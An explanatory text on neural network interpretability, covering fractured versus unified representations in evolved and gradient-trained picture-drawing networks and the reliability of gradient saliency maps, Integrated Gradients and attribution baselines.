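A network's individual units need not each represent something recognisable. Mixing a layer's units together, and undoing the mixing in the next layer's weights, can preserve the information while making every unit look disordered. The gradient-trained copy might therefore have the same organisation as the evolved network, but spread across combinations of units.

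Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the copy was merely a mixed-up version of the evolved network. They first drew each layer's principal components, the combinations of units that account for most of the variation. The copy's components were slightly better organised than its raw units but still far less organised than the evolved network. Kumar's team then changed a random combination of a layer's weights together, which is equivalent to changing one weight after randomly mixing the units. The evolved network still gave meaningful, symmetrical changes, and the copy still gave distortions. If the copy were only mixed up, its changes should have been meaningful too. The tests cannot exclude every hidden order, though. The multiplication network became readable when researchers rearranged its inputs, which is different from mixing its units.

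The unusual mixture of activation functions in these networks could also be responsible, so the researchers trained ordinary layered networks with only ReLU units. Some of those units showed skull shapes, but with irregular fine patterns on top that later layers cancelled out.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The two skull networks differ in much more than the rule that changed their weights. The target picture came from the evolved network, so the task was guaranteed to have a compact solution of the evolved kind. People had also selected the evolved network's ancestors, and people tend to like symmetry and may have favoured pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways. Gradient descent had no such guidance and had to reproduce every pixel.

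An older experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran NEAT without human selection, with Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the Picbreeder networks that drew the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that evolution towards a set goal also produces fractured networks, although a larger network is only indirect evidence of that.

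The copy could also use every connection between neighbouring layers, whereas the evolved network has few connections and its layered version sets all the others to zero. Giving gradient descent the original irregular wiring did not help by itself. Kumar and colleagues tried this from three random starting points, and all three runs got stuck before reproducing the skull.

### Depth and the choice of connections

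Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success with the evolved wiring. They kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which largely encode the evolved network's wiring, set the other weights to random values, and trained the network with a standard optimiser. With suitable settings, many units were symmetrical about the vertical line, but the network never recovered the original's full organisation.

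They also looked for good wiring without copying it from evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, compares the pictures drawn by the units in each layer. When two pictures are nearly the same, it removes one of the units at random, retrains the rest and repeats. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it matters which connections remain.

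To measure the difference, Do and colleagues automated the weight sweep. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Networks from the three standard methods scored 0, and those from similarity-based pruning scored above 0, though as low as 0.05 for the skull. Weights with no visible effect also count toward the score, so a high score does not establish that any unit has a clear meaning.

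The score also depended on the network's depth. When the researchers added or removed up to three layers, it peaked at one depth and fell quickly on either side. The best depth differed between pictures, but they could estimate it roughly from how well the picture compresses as an image file, since complex pictures tended to need more layers. A single network drawing three pictures lost its readable units under the same pruning, which suggests that the method may not carry over to networks with many tasks.

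### Training a network to be easy to compress

Sheppard and colleagues left the wiring alone and changed the loss. They call their method a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It adds a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. An autoencoder can do this well only if its inputs follow a few regular patterns. In the version closest to the skull comparison, each training step works as follows:

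1. The main network processes every pixel, and the method records each hidden unit's picture. It rescales each picture to mean 0 and variance 1, so that the main network cannot lower the penalty just by making its units' values small.
2. The autoencoder compresses each picture of 65,536 values into two numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them, with the help of a label for the unit's layer and type of function.
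3. Gradient descent updates the main network to reduce a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{pixels}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

where $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the autoencoder's average squared error. The autoencoder's weights stay fixed during this update, but backpropagation passes through them to the main network's weights.

4. The main network's weights then stay fixed while the autoencoder trains on the quarter of each picture's pixels that it rebuilt best.

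Step 4 maintains the training pressure on the main network to remove irregular patterns. If the autoencoder trained on all the pixels, it would adapt to these patterns, and the pressure would weaken. The factor $\lambda$ is zero for the first 1,000 training steps and rises to 0.1 by step 5,000, which gives the main network time to start learning the picture.

A second version compresses the values of all the units in a layer at a single pixel. It is easier to apply to large problems because the autoencoder's input does not grow with the number of possible inputs.

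Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly for 50,000 steps. Without the autoencoder, a few hidden units were symmetrical but most were irregular. With it, more units were symmetrical, and some drew recognisable parts of the butterfly. Some random starting points gave poor results, badly chosen settings left the butterfly incomplete, and even the successful networks drew its small body slightly less accurately. The version that compresses each unit's picture also produced many near-duplicate units. Near-duplicates are better than a patchwork, but Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as a sign of fracture, so regular units are not necessarily unified.

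### A quantitative test on division

Judging pictures by eye is subjective, so Sheppard and colleagues also measured how long a transformer takes to solve unseen problems in division modulo 97, a delayed success known as grokking. They trained on half of the 9,312 problems and recorded the first check at which the transformer got at least 99% of the other half right. Every run in the table used a weight decay of 0.03 and a limit of 150,000 steps, and each row covers eight random seeds.

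| Penalty added to weight decay | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Autoencoder on hidden units | 48,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Autoencoder on attention weights | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Same, but the autoencoder trains on all values | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Same, but the autoencoder keeps its random weights | none | 1 of 8 |

In these rows, the autoencoder compresses the values that one hidden unit or one attention weight takes across different problems. The best result is about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. The fourth row shows that training the autoencoder selectively clearly helped. Without weight decay, using the autoencoder on attention weights cut the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs failed to solve the problems within 4 million steps.

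The gain may be smaller in practice than the factor of 12 suggests. Each step takes more computation because the autoencoder also has to be trained. The researchers tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error, but they chose the weight decay partly because it led to reliable success after about 100,000 steps, so a stronger weight decay might have led to faster generalisation. The largest gain came from attention weights, not hidden units. The experiment shows that a preference for regular patterns can speed up generalisation, but the researchers did not test whether people can interpret the resulting transformer.

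Sheppard and colleagues describe two related projects from 2026. Kevin Xu's undergraduate thesis uses total variation, a measure of how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, to study and improve the hidden units of picture-drawing networks. Maksim Kazanskii penalises variation in a layer that the layer's top principal components do not capture. The penalty made grokking about twice as fast in transformers and up to 52 times as fast in another type of network.

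### Why the inside matters if the picture is right

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the internal structure of networks that draw the same picture affects how they learn later. They took the evolved skull, butterfly and apple networks, along with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and trained each on one part of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth. The target changed in small stages, for example towards an open mouth, and then back to the original. After each of 30 such cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

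The evolved networks kept the rest of the picture largely intact. The gradient-trained copies deteriorated far more, even though the researchers had searched for their best depth, size, optimiser and type of unit. As a control, the researchers used a skull with an X painted on one side, which fits no regularity in the evolved network, and every network did badly.

The open mouth and most of the other targets were made by varying a weight in the evolved network, which could have favoured that network unfairly. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network still forgot less on both, but some other edited targets did not work as well.

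Results like these are evidence against entanglement, but they provide less evidence about fracture. In the $|x|$ example, training on the right half never changes $b$, so the fractured formula would pass the same test perfectly despite having no single mechanism for symmetry.

### Thin evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured and entangled too, and that superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, may be a consequence. No one can draw a language model's units as complete pictures, so their evidence comes mainly from the model's answers. GPT-3 (released in 2020) answered 9 in all three trials when asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 in all three when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different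 objects.

The errors show that its answer depended on something irrelevant. But a model with a single procedure for adding could make the same mistake if it misread one of the numbers when the objects were animals. GPT-4 no longer made this error, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement does not show whether it has one general procedure or separate ones that cover more cases.

Their example from GPT-4o in April 2025 is also ambiguous. The model correctly replaced every other number in a list, but when it had to replace every other word in a sentence, it also changed words it should have left alone. Two of its three answers changed "am" to "are" after replacing "I" with "You" or "We". The model may have separate procedures for words and numbers, or one procedure that competes with a strong tendency to write grammatical sentences.

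Later evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that kept its meaning. They also cite studies that found regular internal patterns in language models for concepts such as colours and the days of the week. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics more regularly than rare ones, but this is a conjecture.

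### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues attribute fracture to what they call conventional use of gradient descent, in which it adjusts a fixed architecture towards a single target. They explicitly avoid concluding that every system trained with gradient descent must be fractured. The later experiments support this narrower claim, because changing the wiring or adding a penalty led gradient descent to more regular units.

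Gradient descent can also preserve existing good organisation. Lehman and Stanley's evolved networks kept their structure through repeated cycles of ordinary gradient training, provided the new targets suited that structure and changed gradually. But when the researchers added spare units with nearly zero outgoing weights, forgetting increased with the number of units added. They think training turned the spare units into new features that helped with the pixels being trained but did not follow the organisation of the rest.

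The task matters as well. The addition networks studied by Nanda and colleagues were also trained by gradient descent, but they learned a single general method, which weight decay seems to have favoured over stored answers. The skull copy was trained on every pixel of its picture, and Kumar and colleagues list no weight decay among its settings, so drawing the two sides separately was not penalised.

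So the update rule neither forces a network to be fractured nor works against fracture. Any bias toward one symmetrical unit over two unrelated units that produce the same picture has to come from elsewhere, such as the starting weights, the wiring or an added penalty. In Picbreeder, it came from the people choosing the pictures.

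## Testing gradient maps on images where the evidence is known

Researchers drew the skull networks' hidden units as complete pictures, but nobody can do this for an image classifier, so people often use a gradient map to find out what a classifier relies on. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which pixels the classifier used, so nobody can check whether the map is right. One way to test gradient maps is to build images with the evidence in a known place.

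Gradient maps rely on the assumption, as stated by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. We can test this assumption on images where the evidence is known.

### A digit and an uninformative patch

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other holds a square patch of straight lines that looks the same for both labels. The two blocks appear in random order.

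Shah and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on these images, with and without adversarial training. All reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Setting every pixel in the patch's block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the decisions depended on the digit.

The gradient of the predicted class's logit highlighted only the digit in the adversarially trained networks, but both the digit and the patch in the ordinary networks. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. Leftover randomness from the starting weights did not explain the results, since the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

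### Feature leakage

The proposed explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other training images had their evidence. To test this, Shah and colleagues built a second data set in which the digit was always on top. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the patch. The networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing, on images with the digit at the bottom. A network trained only with the digit on top does not need to respond to digit shapes at the bottom, whereas a network trained on the original data must detect digits in both positions.

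Shah and colleagues found the same problem when they tried five other attribution methods on the ordinary networks, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers part of an image and records how the output changes. All five highlighted the patch as well as the digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward through the network and divides the output among the units of each layer, highlighted only the patch in some images.

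### Why sharing a unit costs less weight

A simplified problem shows where the leakage comes from. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are 0, so the last five never carry evidence. The network has one layer of ReLU units.

One solution gives each of the first five inputs its own pair of units, one for +1 and one for −1. If every weight has size 1, the output equals the label and the squares of the twenty weights add up to 20. Another solution needs just two units, which both use the sum $s$ of the first five inputs:

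$$f = \sqrt6\,\big[\max(0,\,1+s) - \max(0,\,1-s)\big]$$

Its output is about ±4.9, and its squared weights, including the constants, sum to 24. Scaling all the weights down until the output is ±1 reduces that sum to 4.9, so the shared solution gets the same result with about a quarter of the squared weight.

The saving matters because once a network trained with the cross-entropy loss classifies every example correctly, the loss can fall further only if the outputs grow. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach showed that in an extremely wide network, gradient descent, if it converges, ends at the solution with the highest minimum score for a given total squared weight. Shah and colleagues use this result in their proof. They take any unit with unequal weights from the relevant inputs and replace the largest and smallest with their average. This does not lower the unit's contribution to the score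 or raise its squared weight, so a solution with equal weights is among the best.

The shared solution gives the five relevant inputs equal weights and depends only on their sum, so all five have the same gradient in every example, including the four that are 0. The gradient correctly rules out the last five inputs but does not identify the one that carries the evidence. The theorem also holds with a little noise in the inputs. It proves that such a solution exists among the best ones, but not that training must reach it. However, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units did behave this way.

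The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who can move every input by 0.35 can lower the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverse the answer. The attack does less if the network has separate units, each with an incoming weight of 3 and a constant of −1. The unit for the true evidence still outputs 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95, and the four opposing units reach at most 0.05 each. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training finds a solution of this form, which has a gradient only at the input with the evidence. They could not prove it, but their trained networks mostly had negative constants, as the conjecture predicts.

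Despite the leakage, the gradient correctly measures what the output responds to, since raising one of the empty inputs in the shared solution would raise the output. Removing that input would change nothing, because it is already 0. Shah and colleagues accept that the highlighted patch makes sense in hindsight as a place where a change would matter. But they object that people use these maps to find out which part of a particular image mattered, and would wrongly conclude that the patch did.

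### Keeping some pixels and retraining

Photographs have no block that researchers know to be empty, so testing gradients on them takes an indirect method. Shah and colleagues call theirs DiffROAR. It extends remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test by Sara Hooker and colleagues, and works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their input gradients.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top $k$% of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set the other pixels to zero.
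3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy, and test it on new images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the largest gradients mark the evidence, the result should be positive. A random ranking gives zero on average.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
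|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10 |
| Clothes | Fully connected | About the same as a random ranking | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Negative below $k$ = 40 | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Convolutional | Negative below $k$ = 40 | Positive |

A negative score means that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The effect varied with the type of network. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test on three other ordinarily trained convolutional networks, the scores at $k$ = 20 were roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. So the gradients ranked pixels about as well as chance for two of the ordinary networks, and slightly worse for the third.

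### What a retrained network can measure

Retraining deals with a weakness of the simpler deletion test, which blanks out the top-ranked pixels and measures how much the original network's output drops. A photograph with blanked-out pixels looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may drop for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues also computed their scores without retraining. Ordinary convolutional networks still failed, but ordinary fully connected networks now passed.

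DiffROAR evaluates retrained networks, so it does not examine the original one. For the classifier with two identical inputs and weights (1, 0), the gradient correctly ranks the first input above the second, which the model ignores. But a new model trained on either input alone classifies perfectly, so DiffROAR is zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit for data with redundant inputs, and note that the test assumes the new network learns the same features as the old one.

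A correct gradient can get a negative score. In the two-sensor example with noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor has the larger weight. A model trained on the suppressor alone is right 50% of the time and a model trained on the other sensor alone 84.1%, so DiffROAR is −34 points. The gradient is still correct, because the output of the best classifier does respond more to the suppressor. The negative scores on photographs could come from pixels that act like the suppressor, from feature leakage or from something else, and the test cannot distinguish these causes.

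The pattern of blanks can also reveal the label. If a method kept the left half of every picture the network calls a cat and the right half of every picture it calls a dog, a new network could tell the classes apart by checking which side is black. Shah and colleagues found that filling the blanks with random noise instead of zeros did not change their CIFAR-10 results, but noise also shows where the blanks are.

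DiffROAR therefore measures whether the top-ranked pixels contain more usable information about the label than the bottom-ranked ones. The result depends on both the data and the ranking, and it does not directly test whether the ranking describes the original network. BlockMNIST provides stronger evidence about that, because the researchers checked that the network's decisions did not need the patch.

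### Replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

A more basic requirement is that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

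The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

| Method | After replacing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
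|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Guided Backprop produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a network with random weights, so a doctor would have learned nothing from the map about how the trained network judged age.

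The result for Integrated Gradients is mixed, although Shah and colleagues list it among the methods that fail. The map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomized, but the correlation between the original and new rankings, counting signs, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. This difference was not visible from brightness alone.

### Why a failing map looks like an edge detector

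An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. They traced part of the resemblance to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose an arbitrary, untrained filter multiplies each pixel by 3 and subtracts its two neighbours, a ReLU unit follows at each position, and the output is the sum of the units.

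| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter total | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row continues at the same brightness on both sides. Where the brightness is even, every unit is on and the gradient is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for both dark and bright pixels. At the edge, the fourth unit has a negative total and switches off. This changes the gradient of the pixels that feed it, so the edge stands out. The values would differ with another filter, so plain gradients can still pass the weight test.

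Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also get structure from the input itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are, and the map has to be shaped like the digit. Guided Backprop does not multiply by the input, but Weili Nie and colleagues concluded from a theoretical analysis that it partly reconstructs the image.

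### Objections to the randomisation tests

Passing these tests shows at most that a map depends on the model. Plain gradients pass, yet on BlockMNIST they highlight a patch that the network does not need. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would also pass, because two noise maps are nearly uncorrelated. Adebayo and colleagues measured a rank correlation of about 0.0002 between random maps when calibrating their scores.

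Computing each attribution twice on the unchanged network exposes the noise method, because it shows how much the scores vary by chance. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) did this before replacing any weights. It found that methods which remove inputs and measure the effect pass the weight test reliably. Its theory gives an upper limit on how much an attribution can change when the model changes slightly. This does not guarantee that a large change in the model will produce a large change in the attribution, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

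The order in which layers are randomized also matters. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is about the problems with starting from the output. One problem is that after the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still detect the same shapes. A faithful map of this partly random network may well resemble the original map, and the resemblance would not be evidence against the method.

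*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object, a map that only traces outlines will cover that object for any network. The researchers therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. These images gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. Guided Backprop failed in 2018 on the images and networks in that study, but it may not fail on others.

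### Tests in use in 2026

Researchers still use the weight test, but interpret it more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the last three fully connected layers of a photograph classifier with noise and described the test as a complementary diagnostic, citing its known shortcomings. But it treats the variant whose maps changed most as the best performer. The noise method would rank first by that criterion, so the ranking is informative only alongside other measures.

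*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the whole backward calculation instead of the final map. It describes an attribution as many weighted paths from the output back to the inputs, and measures the distance between the paths of two networks. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps looked alike, so a similar map does not prove that the calculation ignored the weights. But someone who sees only the map cannot use this difference, because it disappears before the last step.

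*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) combines a deletion test with a weight-randomization test on networks that plan delivery routes. It alters the customers an attribution method ranks highest and counts how often the network chooses a different next stop. It does the same with a copy that has random weights. If the two counts are about equal, the attribution cannot be trusted. Different methods also gave different explanations of the same network type. For one type, gradients put about 60% of the credit on vehicle capacity and customer demand, while Integrated Gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows.

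Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite evaluations that used the same benchmarks but reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They attribute many of these conflicts to choices that researchers often don't report, such as what replaces a missing input, and propose that every study report these choices.

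Images where the evidence is known could settle some of these disputes, provided that the network uses that evidence. Many benchmarks on photographs score a map by how much of it falls on the labelled object. *Playing the Network Backward* reports such a localisation score of 0.711 for one version of its method on a vision transformer, and 0.624 when plain gradients replaced its treatment of the attention layers. But a high score suggests a faithful map only if the classifier relies on the object. For the lipstick detector that relied on the eyes, a faithful map would score poorly, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lips would score well.

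Synthetic images avoid part of this problem because researchers decide where the evidence goes. In 2025, Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images with the same design as BlockMNIST, plus correlated noise. But on one set of these images, edge detectors matched the attribution methods, even though an edge detector's map doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

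## Integrated Gradients on functions simple enough to check by hand

If we know where the evidence in an image is, we know where an attribution map should be bright, but not how much credit each pixel should get. For a function of one or two inputs, we can work out the credit by hand and compare it with an attribution method's scores.

### A large effect with a small slope

The function

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

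climbs steeply from 0 and levels off just below 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.993. Setting the input to 0 would lower the output to 0, so all of it depends on the input. But the input gradient, $5e^{-5x}$, has fallen from 5 at $x = 0$ to 0.034 at $x = 1$, and a gradient map would show the input as almost irrelevant. The gradient correctly measures the effect of a small change, since raising $x$ to 1.1 adds only 0.003 to the output. It misses the rise that took place between 0 and 1. Researchers call this problem saturation.

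A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value. In a linear model this is the weight times the input, which is exactly what the input adds to the output. The variant does not help with saturation, because a gradient of 0.034 at an input of 1 still gives a score of 0.034. It can also overcount. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), it gives each input a score of 6, so the scores sum to 12 although the output is 6.

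### Adding up gradients along a path

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which works like Expected Gradients but uses a single comparison case. This case, called the baseline $x'$, stands for the absence of any signal, as a black image does for photographs. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$. The score for input $i$ is

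$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. For the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is

$$\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$$

which is the full rise in the output. (The same formula works for hidden units in place of inputs.)

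The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores add up to the change in output because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each input's gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$, and integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the point on the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first input's score is 2 times the average of $3\alpha$, and the second's is 3 times the average of $2\alpha$. Both scores are 3, and they add up to 6, the change in output.

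In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. If each step uses the gradient at its far end, the saturating function gets a score of 0.874 with 20 steps, 0.944 with 50 and 0.969 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to compare the sum with the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and to use more steps if the two are too far apart.

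### Why choose this method over others?

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust deletion tests because a bad result could come from unnatural images, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, and they found no test that could separate the three. So they listed properties that any good attribution method should have and looked for a method that has them.

One of these is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. For example, the functions

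$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

are equal everywhere, although a network would compute them with different hidden units. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the two networks different scores.

SHAP, which averages what each input adds to subsets of the others, is also complete but splits the total differently. The average gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and there are $n$ inputs in all, the score is

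$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The missing inputs can take their values from a baseline or from other examples in the data.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign credit differently for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. SHAP with the same baseline gives each input ½, because whichever is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer somewhat subjective. SHAP's answer fits when the question is what happens if an input is removed, since removing either one lowers the output to 0, while the Integrated Gradients answer fits when the question is about small changes, since changing $x_2$ slightly has no effect.

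### The same score for opposite slopes

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the size and sign of a score are meaningful because of completeness. That meaning is narrower than it looks. The table compares the saturating function with two others at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 1 | Gradient at 1 | Integrated Gradients | Change in output if $x$ rises to 1.1 |
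|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - e^{-5x}$ | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 | +0.003 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| $x - \sin(2\pi x)$ | 1 | −5.28 | 1 | −0.49 |

The last two functions have the same score, but raising the input increases the output of one and sharply reduces the output of the other. Between 0 and 1, the third function's gradient ranges from −5.28 to 7.28 but averages 1.

Any complete method would give these scores, because with a single input the score has to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Running the model at both points and subtracting gives the same number. A positive score means that the output is higher than at the baseline, but increasing the input further might not raise the output.

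### The choice of baseline

The score also depends on the baseline. For the saturating function at $x = 1$, a baseline of 0 gives 0.993, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.075, a baseline of 1 gives 0 and a baseline of 2 gives −0.007. All four scores satisfy completeness, since each equals the function's value at $x = 1$ minus its value at the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction. The baseline should also contain no signal. An attacker could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until the model's output for "elephant" was zero, but using the altered photograph as a baseline would leave traces of it in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image.

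Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that recoding the data can change an explanation even if the model's decisions stay the same. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the constant term $b$ of each first-layer unit to compensate:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every hidden unit then has the same total as before, so the two networks have the same weights, outputs and input gradients.

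Suppose a unit computes $2x$ from a pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Subtracting 1 from every brightness shifts the range to −1 to 0, and a unit that gives the same outputs on the shifted values computes $2x + 2$.

| Pixel | Output of both units | Gradient × input, first unit | Gradient × input, second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | −2 |

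The units here are linear, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same scores as gradient × input. In the second coding, 0 is white, so the scores measure the difference from a white pixel. If the baseline is black (0 in the first coding and −1 in the second), the scores are 2 for white and 0 for black in both codings.

Kindermans and colleagues did this with a network that read handwritten digits. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients produced identical maps for the two, but gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 produced different ones. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave matching maps when the shift was the same for every pixel. When they instead added a checkerboard to every image, the checkerboard appeared in the map because the uniform baseline did not contain it.

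They also made the map for one chosen digit show a hand-drawn cat, while the network still recognised the digit. They divided the scores they wanted by the gradients for that digit to get the input values that would produce those scores. They then shifted the whole data set towards those values, by at most 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible.

Shifting the baseline together with the data solves the problem for Integrated Gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this as a property of the method. If the input and baseline shift together and the model is adjusted to match, the scores stay the same. In the checkerboard example, the right baseline is the checkerboard itself. The method is therefore consistent, but someone who sees only the second network has no obvious way to know that a checkerboard represents the absence of a signal. Kindermans and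 colleagues worry more about audio and text, where people cannot spot a strange baseline by looking at it.

### An impossibility theorem

A better baseline would not remove the gap between a score and the model's behaviour near the case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove this for a whole family of methods. Their theorem, which they first published as a preprint in 2022, places two conditions on the attribution method:

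- It is complete. The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output over a set of comparison cases.
- It is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, the method scores each input by its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The model class must include functions that behave one way near the case and another way further away, a requirement neural networks easily meet. The baseline, or some of the comparison cases, must lie outside the region near the case.

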